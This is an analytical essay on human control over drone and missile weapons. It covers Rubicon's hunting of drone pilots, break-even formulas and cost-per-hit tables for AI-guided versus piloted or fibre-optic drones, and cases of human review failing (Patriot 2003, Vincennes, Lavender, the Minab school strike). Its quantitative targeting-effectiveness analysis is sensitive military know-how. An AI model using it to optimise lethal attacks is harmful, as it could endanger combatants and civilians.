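An enemy with the right receivers can trace a transmission to its source and attack the people there. Russia's Rubicon Center specialises in hunting drone crews. The defence ministry set it up in August 2024, and it grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 by the spring of 2026, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026). Its standard detachment includes two radio reconnaissance teams. prm.ua's *The superiority of Ukrainian drones is under threat*, citing the Financial Times, says that Rubicon can detect operators up to 10 km from the front. Rubicon targets pilots because they are harder to replace than drones, according to a Ukrainian operator quoted in Semafor's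 *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025).

The most alarming figure for Rubicon's effect comes from an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, which says one brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week. The article doesn't name the brigade or say where the report appeared. Lister and Gak's *Russia's drone revolution heaps pressure on Ukrainian defenses* is better sourced. It cites a battalion commander in Ukraine's 93rd Brigade, who said that within a week of Rubicon's arrival the unit had lost most of its vehicles, drone launch sites, antennas and communications equipment, but it doesn't give the number of pilots killed or wounded. Rubicon's own videos showed 31 strikes in January 2025 and 2,246 that November, by the count in the Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling*. The newspaper could not verify these strikes, which targeted drones and equipment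 as well as people.

Rubicon clearly does serious damage, but it is unclear how much of it is due to radio transmissions. Rubicon also attacks supply vehicles, and a crew driving boxes of drones to the front is visible from the air whether or not it transmits. Automating the last kilometre of a flight would do little to protect this crew, who would still transmit during the rest of it. Moving the pilot to a distant city helps more, but the unit then needs an antenna or a satellite terminal near the front, and Rubicon has become precise enough to hit those too.

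### The break-even condition

The alternative to a link is onboard guidance. Software on the drone follows a target through the camera and steers towards it, so the drone can continue when the signal disappears. Whether this produces more hits depends on three rates. Let *s* be the share of flights on which the link survives long enough, *h* the share of those flights on which the pilot hits, and *a* the share of all flights on which a self-guided drone hits. Autonomy hits more when

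*a* > *s* × *h*.

If the link survives heavy jamming on 30 percent of flights, and a pilot with a working link hits 60 percent of the time, the pilot hits on 18 percent of flights. Onboard guidance that hits 50 percent of the time is less accurate than a pilot with a working link, but under this jamming it would hit nearly three times as often. A fibre-optic cable that survives on 95 percent of flights would raise the pilot's hit rate to 57 percent, which is higher than the software's, and keep a person in control until impact. With these hit rates, the link has to survive on more than about 83 percent of flights for the pilot to hit more often than the software.

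Price matters as well. Jajcay put the cost of an FPV sortie at about $500 and said that a drone with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one. If onboard guidance adds $100, the illustrative case looks like this:

| Method | Hits per 100 launches | Cost per drone | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with jammed radio | 18 | $500 | $2,800 |
| Onboard guidance | 50 | $600 | $1,200 |
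| Pilot with cable | 57 | $1,000 | $1,750 |

A unit with $60,000 could buy 100 self-guided drones and expect 50 hits, or 60 drones controlled by a person through a cable and expect 34. Human control by cable therefore means 16 fewer hits if the unit is limited by money, but no fewer if it is limited by the number of drones it can launch.

The condition counts only hits on the intended targets. Suppose the 100 self-guided drones also attacked two civilian vehicles that pilots would have spared. The unit would then attack one civilian vehicle for every eight of its 16 extra hits. Few commanders could defend that trade if a cable was available, but they might find it harder to refuse if the only alternative was the jammed radio.

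### Where the Ukrainian hit rates come from

Supporters of onboard guidance often cite figures from Ukraine that 10 to 20 percent of drones hit their targets under manual control and 70 to 80 percent do with guidance. Breaking Defense (2025) repeated the resulting claim that guided drones are three or four times as likely to hit. The figures come from Bondar's study, which reports that multiple interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed they were correct. They therefore rest on informed opinion rather than on a trial in which the same pilots attacked the same kinds of target with and without guidance.

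Some of the people Bondar interviewed also sell the technology. The Fourth Law, one of the companies in the study, later told UNITED24 Media that its module made strikes two to four times as effective for 10 percent more cost. The 80 percent figure also predates the study. In July 2024 Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, predicted to Reuters that AI-operated FPV drones could reach hit rates of around 80 percent. Bondar's interviewees may have been reporting results they had seen since then, or repeating a number already well known in the industry.

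The lower figure is just as doubtful, because it depends on the pilot. Elsewhere in the study, frontline operators put the success rate at 10 to 15 percent for most FPV missions and 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled pilots. But Makarchuk told Reuters that most units managed 30 to 50 percent and only new pilots fell as low as 10. Reaching 75 percent would be a fivefold gain for a pilot who starts at 15 percent, but less than a doubling for a skilled pilot who starts at 40. The study also says that guidance lets a unit use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, but the percentages imply roughly the same reduction, so this probably isn't separate evidence.

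Jajcay's count comes closest to a measurement, although it covers only one team and no guided drones. The team hit its intended target, with the charge exploding, on 43 percent of sorties. Counting the missions it refused because of weather, faults or jamming as attempts lowers the rate to between 20 and 30 percent. Another weapon had already struck the vast majority of the team's targets, which matters because a damaged vehicle is less likely to drive off.

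These numbers allow a rough check on the claim for guidance. Jamming and interference ended about 37 percent of the team's sorties, so the link survived on 63 percent at most. The 43 hits came from those 63 flights, a rate of 68 percent. If guidance had taken over every flight that lost its link and hit as often as the pilots did, the team would have hit on 68 percent of sorties. That is close to the study's 70 percent, so the high figure is not absurd. But the hit rate would have risen by a factor of only 1.6, well short of three or four.

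Users report different results, in line with the break-even condition. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described a strike on an apparent tank 20 km away and said the team could not have hit it without the additional guidance. CEPA describes another attack at about that distance in which the link was patchy but the lock on the target held. At such ranges *s* is small, and almost any guidance beats the pilot. The advantage shrinks at shorter ranges. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) contrasts developers' claims of 80 percent with the mixed results reported by a drone commander in Ukraine's National Guard who had tested such drones, and its headline calls human pilots "superior".

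A defence source told Janes in September 2026 that Ukrainian forces had launched more than 10,000 Hornet drones, which have a range of over 200 km, at targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Ukraine would not buy drones on that scale if they kept missing, but Janes gives no hit rate, and the 70 to 80 percent figure remains an estimate that nobody appears to have tested in public.

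### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone sends pictures and receives commands through a cable, thinner than fishing line, that it unreels as it flies. Jammers cannot interrupt this link. The drone is also hard to detect by radio, and the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* puts the risk that an enemy will intercept the control signals at almost nil. The cable works behind hills and inside buildings, where radio fails. A team commander in Ukraine's Achilles regiment told the Kyiv Independent that cable drones were "really great" for flying into a hangar to see what was there and striking it at once.

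Russia was the first to use fiber-optic drones in large numbers, against the Ukrainian troops who had entered its Kursk region in August 2024 and depended on a single supply road. Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* says that the drones contributed to Ukraine losing 25 percent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk and helped make its position there unsustainable. Although other things also went wrong for Ukraine in Kursk, Russia gained a great deal from a better communications link while its pilots kept full control.

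Ukraine has since adopted cable drones too. By September 2026 they made up 70 percent of the drones its National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

The 95 percent survival rate in the illustrative case is nevertheless generous. UAS Vision's *Accuracy Comparison of Ukrainian and Russian Fiber Optic Drones* reports an estimate by Oleksii Babenko, founder of the Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy, that only 10 to 30 percent of Ukrainian cable drones reached targets up to 15 km away, and up to 50 percent with 10 km spools. It also reports intercepted radio traffic suggesting that 80 percent of Russian cable drones reached targets up to 20 km away. If pilots hit with 60 percent of the drones that arrive, the Russian cable gives a 48 percent hit rate, just short of the illustrative 50 percent for onboard guidance. The Ukrainian cable gives 30 percent at best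 and 6 percent at worst, and the lower figure is no better than jammed radio. These figures rest on one manufacturer's estimates and intercepted radio traffic, and the lowest is doubtful because the National Guard would hardly have switched to cable if 90 percent of its drones failed to arrive. Still, they suggest that manufacturing quality can matter as much as whether a person or a machine guides the drone.

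Poor manufacturing was one complaint. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), a soldier described taking risks to haul bad drones out and return with working ones. Cables also snap regularly on long flights, and the crew then loses the drone, sometimes well short of the target. DroneXL (2026) reports that one Ukrainian platoon has tested a drone with a backup radio, which adds about $60 to the price. The radio is worth having where the cable breaks out of jammers' range.

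The range of fibre-optic drones has grown faster than their usefulness at long distances. Ordinary models exceed 30 km, one Ukrainian unit has reached about 40 km, and an expert quoted in RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions cables of 50 km. But a longer cable makes the spool heavier, so the drone has less capacity for explosives unless it is made larger. The Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal, citing Bloomberg, says that the warhead loses much of its effect beyond 15 km, while Ukraine's newer AI-guided drones strike up to 150 km behind the front. Unmanned Aerial Online's *Fiber-Optic FPV Drones* (2026) names the spool, the cable's weight and the danger of snagging as the real limits.

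A cable drone can't circle a target or double back without risking a snag, so a pilot who has doubts on the first approach may not get a second look. Several operators whom Jajcay met refused to use cable drones for such reasons. But a cable drone can land beside a road and wait for hours until a vehicle comes past, because it has no radio transmitter draining the battery. Its pilot then has plenty of time to study the target.

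### Who chose the target

The phrase "attack without a link" is often used for two different kinds of drone. With the first, a person finds the target on the screen, confirms it and locks the drone on to it, and the software only steers. This is called last-mile guidance in Ukraine, and the 70 to 80 percent figure refers largely to such drones. With the second, the software decides what to attack. A drone whose software only steers, as may be true of Octopus, is semi-autonomous in US terms.

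A drone that guides itself on to a target chosen by a person needs a link only until it locks on. Bondar estimates that software in combat can usually recognise a target from about 1 km away, well outside the 200 to 300 metres that a portable jammer covers. If the link survives until lock-on in 80 percent of flights, and the drone then hits 60 percent of the time, it hits in 48 percent of all flights, compared with 50 percent for the drone in the earlier example that needed no link. Keeping the person's choice of target therefore lowers the hit rate by two percentage points, while keeping the person in contact until impact, over the jammed radio, lowers it by 32. Wide-area jamming would increase the first loss. If only half the links survived until lock-on, the hit rate would fall to 30 percent.

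An operator who loses the link after lock-on can no longer call off the drone. At 100 km/h it needs 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre, long enough for a bus to pull up beside the target. But nobody can recall a mortar shell either, and armies have never treated that as a loss of human control. Unlike a shell, the drone might switch to something else if its software loses the target. Even so, a rule that requires contact until impact holds an FPV drone to a stricter standard than the mortar that would replace it.

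The case for letting the machine choose is much less well documented. According to a report published on 10 June 2026, Ukrainian forces sent ten drones to find and attack Russian soldiers by themselves near Chasiv Yar. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes the attack as a test around the middle of 2024 in which the drones, once in what the report called "Terminator mode", cut their communications and killed soldiers with no human oversight. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* says instead that the drones "were cut off" from their link. The difference matters because the second wording means the drones may have lost human supervision to jamming rather than by plan.

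The only source for this account is the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. It also conflicts with Bondar's study, which found that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has since acknowledged tests in Crimea of systems that select targets independently, which makes the account plausible. But it doesn't include how many of the ten drones hit or what else they might have hit, so readers cannot judge whether the machine selected its targets well.

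Investigators have physical evidence for the second incident. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. It had cameras but no antenna, and none of the roughly six drones in its group was transmitting, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times. These facts alone are weak evidence of autonomy, because Russia also flies Molniyas by cable, as NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* reports, and a drone heading for preset coordinates needs no antenna either. Stronger evidence comes from the onboard computer, where Ukrainian experts say they found pictures of the terrain for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack.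 Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and the manufacturer confirmed the type of computer from their photographs, but the finding about the fatal drone comes from Ukrainian officials and experts.

People had sent the drone to that particular gas station. Once it was near, the software picked the exact target, most likely the propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). The software's choice was therefore narrow, and one could even argue that the tanks at a named gas station are a specific target group that an operator had selected, as the US definition puts it. The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get around a building and blew up against a wall, as The Insider also reports.

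So the three deaths are poor evidence that machines choose worse targets than people. People chose the gas station, and local air-defence officials say Russia has been aiming such drones at civilian objects. A Russian pilot with a perfect link might have steered around the wall and hit the propane. Live control could have saved the three people only if the pilot had seen them and been willing to turn the drone away, and few pilots may be willing to do that in a force that sends drones to gas stations.

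For a military that does want to avoid such attacks, jamming near the target is a good reason to allow onboard guidance but a weak reason to let software choose the target. Distance is also a weak reason, because people can choose fixed targets, such as a refinery or a depot, before launch. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone has attacked targets more than 1,250 km away with an operator steering most of the final approach by hand, according to Bondar, though officials won't explain how they keep the link. Letting software choose helps most against moving targets in places that no cable reaches and where the radio fails before anyone can lock on. There, the commander must either let the software choose or forgo the attack. If the software chooses, people can control the attack only through limits on area and duration that they set before launch.

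## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Human approval adds seconds to each attack and requires staff and a communications link. It is worthwhile only if the reviewer makes better decisions than the weapon would alone. A reviewer can stop a wrong attack, but can also refuse a right one or take so long that the target gets away.

### The test of a reviewer

Suppose a weapon proposes 100 attacks, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The reviewer stops 5 of the wrong ones but also refuses 5 of the right ones, and the delay prevents another 4 right ones. The force has given up 9 right attacks to prevent 5 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong attack does more than 1.8 times as much harm as losing a right one.

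In general, let *q* be the share of proposed attacks that are wrong and *k* the share of those that the reviewer catches. Let *r* be the share of right attacks that the reviewer refuses, *d* the share of right attacks lost to delay, and *v* the number of right attacks a commander would give up to prevent one wrong one. Review is worth its cost when

*q* × *k* × *v* > (1 − *q*) × (*r* + *d*).

Review is harder to justify when a weapon makes fewer mistakes. If only one proposed attack in 100 is wrong and the reviewer performs as before, *v* has to be about 20 for review to be worthwhile. Many commanders would accept that figure if the wrong attacks hit airliners, but hardly any would if those attacks only wasted ammunition on decoys.

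The reviewer must also block a larger share of wrong attacks than of right ones. Someone who refuses a fifth of all requests at random prevents 2 of the 10 wrong attacks and 18 of the 90 right ones, and an automated random process would do the same in less time.

A force can't tell from approval rates which kind of reviewer it has. A reviewer who approves 90 of the 100 attacks may have stopped every wrong one or none of them. To find out, the force has to slip known errors into the requests during exercises and count how many the reviewer catches.

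### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units engaged 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged that eight of those engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. The other two were against a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and they killed three airmen.

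The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the classification criteria were broad enough to fit a descending jet because programmers had written them to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado also failed to answer the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, an automatic radio query to which friendly aircraft reply in code. Its IFF power supply had most likely failed without warning the crew. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

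The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and received no IFF reply. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider picture of the air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, three times as long as the 20-second approvals in the earlier examples. They fired, following the rules of engagement and their training, which had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

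Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. This precaution contributed to the next shootdown, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18. Like the captains of the Stark and the Hanit, the officer was mistaken about the state of the defences. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the interceptor in flight, which Hawley considered unfair.

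Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. The two shootdowns amount to about one error per 20,000 friendly flights. Even at that very low rate, 18 percent of the American engagements were wrong, because friendly flights so outnumbered missiles. In a test with equal numbers of aircraft and missiles, the system would probably have looked almost perfect.

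*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified tracks, but that this knowledge did not reach operator training. According to an Army briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other air traffic had atrophied. Boredom made this worse. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that a system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice, even if somebody is sitting at the console.

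After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. If the order had applied from the start, it might have prevented both mistaken shootdowns but also all nine interceptions. It would then have been justified only if shooting down a friendly aircraft was more than 4.5 times as bad as letting a ballistic missile through, and the coalition feared that such missiles might carry chemical warheads. By that standard the order was probably excessive, though it did no harm because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

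Later changes were more measured. The Defense Science Board called for giving operators more control, repairing the encrypted IFF system and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not make training much longer, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

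### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The ship had Aegis, the Navy's most advanced radar and missile system, but its crew decided to fire. After the attack on the USS Stark the year before, the Navy had stressed to its captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

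The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), the Navy's own history of the event, an operator picked up a military IFF signal, most likely from an F-14 fighter on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. A sailor looked for the flight in the schedule and missed it, partly because the room was dark and the flight was 27 minutes late. The ship broadcast ten warnings on distress frequencies and got no answer.

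The captain, William Rogers, then asked about the aircraft by its track number and heard that it was descending, as an attacker might, when it was actually climbing. The computer had given the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, so the answer Rogers received described the jet. He had less than five minutes to decide, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in an endorsement attached to the investigation that the altitude error probably was not decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and remained silent.

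The crew of the Vincennes misidentified the airliner themselves, from mostly accurate data and a confusing display. Crowe wrote in the official investigation that the sensor data were accurate but that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and had never been advertised as able to. The crew therefore had no correct verdict to overrule. People still sometimes cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), for example, states that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the finding. An automatic Aegis would also have shot down the airliner if its rule had been to fire at unidentified aircraft that approached and ignored warnings.

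Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS Sides, which was also in the area, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. His radar showed it climbing, and its pilot did not react when Carlson aimed his ship's missile radar at it, though a fighter pilot probably would have. But Carlson assumed that the Vincennes had better information and kept his assessment to himself.

The Patriot crews failed to catch the machine's errors, while the crew of the Vincennes made errors of its own. We can't tell from these cases which happens more often, because investigators study the aircraft that crews shoot down and seldom the ones they spare. The day before the Vincennes fired, the crew of the USS Halsey had warned two Iranian aircraft by radio, and both turned away.

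### Experiments on soldiers and civilians

Experimenters can count both kinds of error. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. After practising, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

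People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this automation bias levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a brief introductory course could make reviewers more likely to trust AI too much.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of cases, against 11.6 percent for the public, though the paper's summary tables give 14 and 23 percent. Cadets also followed well-tested advisers nearly twice as often as advisers still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

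In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, when guessing would have given 50. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so the public may have switched more often because they were bad at the task, not because they trusted machines too much. Both groups also treated the algorithm much like the human analyst. Cadets, for example, switched in 6.5 percent of cases after advice from an algorithm and 6.1 percent after advice from a person. The practice scores may be more useful than the switching rates for choosing reviewers, because someone who can identify aircraft unaided can check the machine's answer against their own.

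Rarely changing an answer in response to advice is not always good, because a reviewer who never does so rejects good advice along with bad.

There is far more evidence from outside the military on how people perform together with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. When the person was better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

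The same team has since automated the analysis and applied it to generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the minority of experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. Still, the main pattern matches the earlier study, although the two share almost no experiments.

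So if a weapon identifies targets better than its operator does, requiring the operator's approval will probably lower average accuracy. Approval can still be worthwhile, because average accuracy gives equal weight to blocking a right attack and allowing a wrong one. In the 100-attack example, the weapon alone is right 90 times. With the reviewer, 81 right attacks go ahead and 5 wrong ones are stopped, so accuracy falls to 86 percent, but stopping those 5 may well be worth losing 9 right attacks.

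### How far the experiments apply to combat

The aircraft experiments probably overestimate how well reviewers catch errors, because participants received wrong advice far more often than a Patriot crew would. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people miss more errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A crew that has seen the computer get everything right for a month is likely to be less alert than a student who has just seen it fail twice.

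The participants could also check the advice in the easier rounds because all the features they needed were on the screen, whereas the Patriot crew in Kuwait could not look at the Tornado. In combat, the enemy may also deceive the machine and the reviewer at once, for instance with a decoy.

Soldiers also have advantages over study participants, because they train for the task, work in teams and know that lives depend on them. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people recruited through online work platforms benefited less from AI than other participants, which suggests that their results may understate what professionals can do. The sizes of the effects are therefore weak evidence about any particular weapon. The finding that people tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right is more likely to apply to soldiers, because Patriot crews did the same in a real war.

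### Lavender and the twenty-second approval

Israel's Lavender system has become the standard example of nominal human review. It searches databases of suspected combatants and marks people in Gaza as possible targets, and an officer decides whether to approve an attack. Amoroso and colleagues summarise an investigation by the magazines +972 and Local Call, in which an anonymous source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the person was male. The magazines also reported that about 10 percent of the people the system marked were wrongly selected and had only a loose connection to militant groups or none.

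If these figures are right, a list of 1,000 names contains about 100 errors. A reviewer who checks only each person's sex will catch the women among them but none of the men. Checking the whole list this way takes about five and a half hours. Spending ten minutes on each name would take 167 hours, roughly a week's work for four people, which is very little extra time for deciding whether to kill 1,000 people.

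Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions made within seconds were probably incorrect. They attribute Israel's use of Lavender to the confidence levels commanders accepted under their rules of engagement, citing later press coverage. Both accounts rest on press reports, and both could be partly true, since practice may have varied between units and over time.

The two explanations have different remedies. If officers missed errors because they had only 20 seconds, Israel could have caught more by giving them more time and better evidence. If commanders accepted names on weak evidence, a careful officer might have noticed that a person only loosely fitted the description and still approved the attack because the rules allowed it. Longer reviews would then have achieved little unless commanders also required stronger evidence.

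### The Iran campaign and the Minab school

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and AI-assisted systems helped them reach that pace, according to Homeland Security Newswire. The main system was the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and uses computer vision to find targets. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps had earlier used Maven to match, with 20 people, the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. In the Iran campaign, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders within minutes, a process that had once taken hours or days.

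Hitting a thousand targets a day doesn't by itself show that people skimped on review. That pace is one target every 86 seconds, but twenty people on duty at all times, each reviewing different targets, could spend almost half an hour on each one. Planners can also study fixed sites long before a war begins.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief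 executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The deaths and Maven's use in the campaign are established, but it is unclear whether AI chose the school, ranked it, or merely passed on an old record. Software could have caused the error, but people working from paper files can also bomb a building because of an outdated entry.

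If the press reports are correct, human approval did not help, for reasons that have little to do with speed. A reviewer who reads the same outdated record as the software will reach the same conclusion, however long they take. A recent photograph might have changed the decision, as might the warnings if someone with the power to cancel the strike had acted on them. Because a building doesn't move, another day of checking would have done little harm apart from the loss of surprise. The test's *d* was therefore close to zero, and even a mediocre reviewer with recent photographs would have been worth having.

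### When review adds accuracy

Extra time helps if new evidence arrives while the reviewer waits. The Tornado's flight path would have changed within moments, and waiting to see that would probably have saved its crew. Waiting helps much less when the reviewer is looking at a still image or an old file, unless they use the time to get newer evidence.

Independent information matters more, because it lets a reviewer catch errors the machine can't. Suppose the software misses one error in five. If a person working from a different source also misses one in five, and the two fail independently, only one error in 25 gets past both. If the person relies on the same display and makes the same mistakes, one in five still gets through. The Sides had its own radar and could have given the Vincennes an independent check. The Patriot battery could have received one through the data link it lacked.

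Giving the reviewer a different question from the machine's also helps. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work between them, although this part of their analysis was exploratory and does not prove causation. In air defence, the computer could judge a track's speed and course while the officer checks whether any friendly aircraft is due in the area. The officer would then add knowledge the computer may lack, without having to second-guess the radar.

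A reviewer also needs the power to refuse and no reason to fear using it. Israel's reported practice of judging staff by how many targets they produce discourages refusal. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who wrongly overrides the machine takes the blame personally, while one who goes along with it can blame the machine. The reprimand recommended over the F/A-18 created the opposite incentive, but punishment does little good when an officer did not understand that the order would fire a missile. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework written mainly for civilian uses, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat both understanding and control as conditions for intervening. They warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

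Some of these conditions depend on the weapon's design. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American advocacy group, argues that they are largely fixed once a system is in service. Patriot partly supports this, because its automatic mode gave operators few chances to intervene. But the Army could have corrected the short training, the missing IFF code and the cut-off battery without redesigning the system.

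A reviewer who has only a few seconds, sees nothing but the machine's own display and expects trouble for saying no will catch few errors. The review still takes time, and it may reassure commanders that somebody is checking. If a force can't give its reviewers better information, it should concentrate on limiting what the weapon may attack. The British inquiry concluded that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles should have been much tighter, based on the known threat from Iraq. With narrower criteria, the computer might never have classified the descending Tornado as a missile, in which case the crew would not have had to decide whether to fire on it.

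## Limits set before launch

Programmers could have tightened the Patriot computer's criteria before the battery reached Kuwait. A force can set several such limits in advance, restricting which types of target a weapon may attack, where and for how long it may search, how many attacks it may make, and what confidence level its software must reach before it fires. It can also program the weapon to switch off or self-destruct. These limits take no time during the attack, but they keep the weapon from finding or attacking some lawful targets.

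### The list from Geneva

The UN experts' draft of December 2025 listed nearly all of these limits but gave no figures. It left out the confidence a weapon must reach before it fires, which can matter more than the other limits. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC told delegations early in the final week of talks that the measures set no maximum area or time and reflect what armed forces already do with existing weapons.

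The list had shrunk by then, and the text in front of delegations no longer mentioned the number of attacks. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked the chair to put it back. The text also still lacked the restriction to targets that are military by nature. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked making safeguards optional, while Canada didn't regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. The chair told the later session that the report adopted at the end of that week still contains measures for exercising control. One of them still concerns mission parameters, according to the United Nations transcript of Turkey's statement on the last day. Turkey reads it as allowing a weapon to act by itself, for instance to navigate or to protect itself, within parameters that a person authorised beforehand.

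Delegations agreed on more than these disputes suggest. Israel said that people can exercise judgement when they design a weapon, set its operating parameters and plan its mission, without supervising it continuously. The ICRC, which wants much stricter rules, accepted that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, as long as people control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. But it insisted that every measure on the list is necessary, even if the details vary from case to case.

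### What each limit prevents and what it loses

| Limit | Wrongful attacks it prevents | Lawful targets it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Target types | On a bus or building that has returned to civilian use | Vans carrying troops, houses serving as command posts |
| Area | In places that nobody has checked | Targets that cross the boundary |
| Duration | On civilians who arrive later | Targets that arrive later |
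| Number of attacks | Repetitions of the same mistake | Everything after the last permitted attack |
| Confidence | On civilian objects that resemble targets | Camouflaged, damaged or half-hidden targets |
| Self-deactivation | By a weapon that has strayed or that nobody can reach | Targets that appear after it shuts down |

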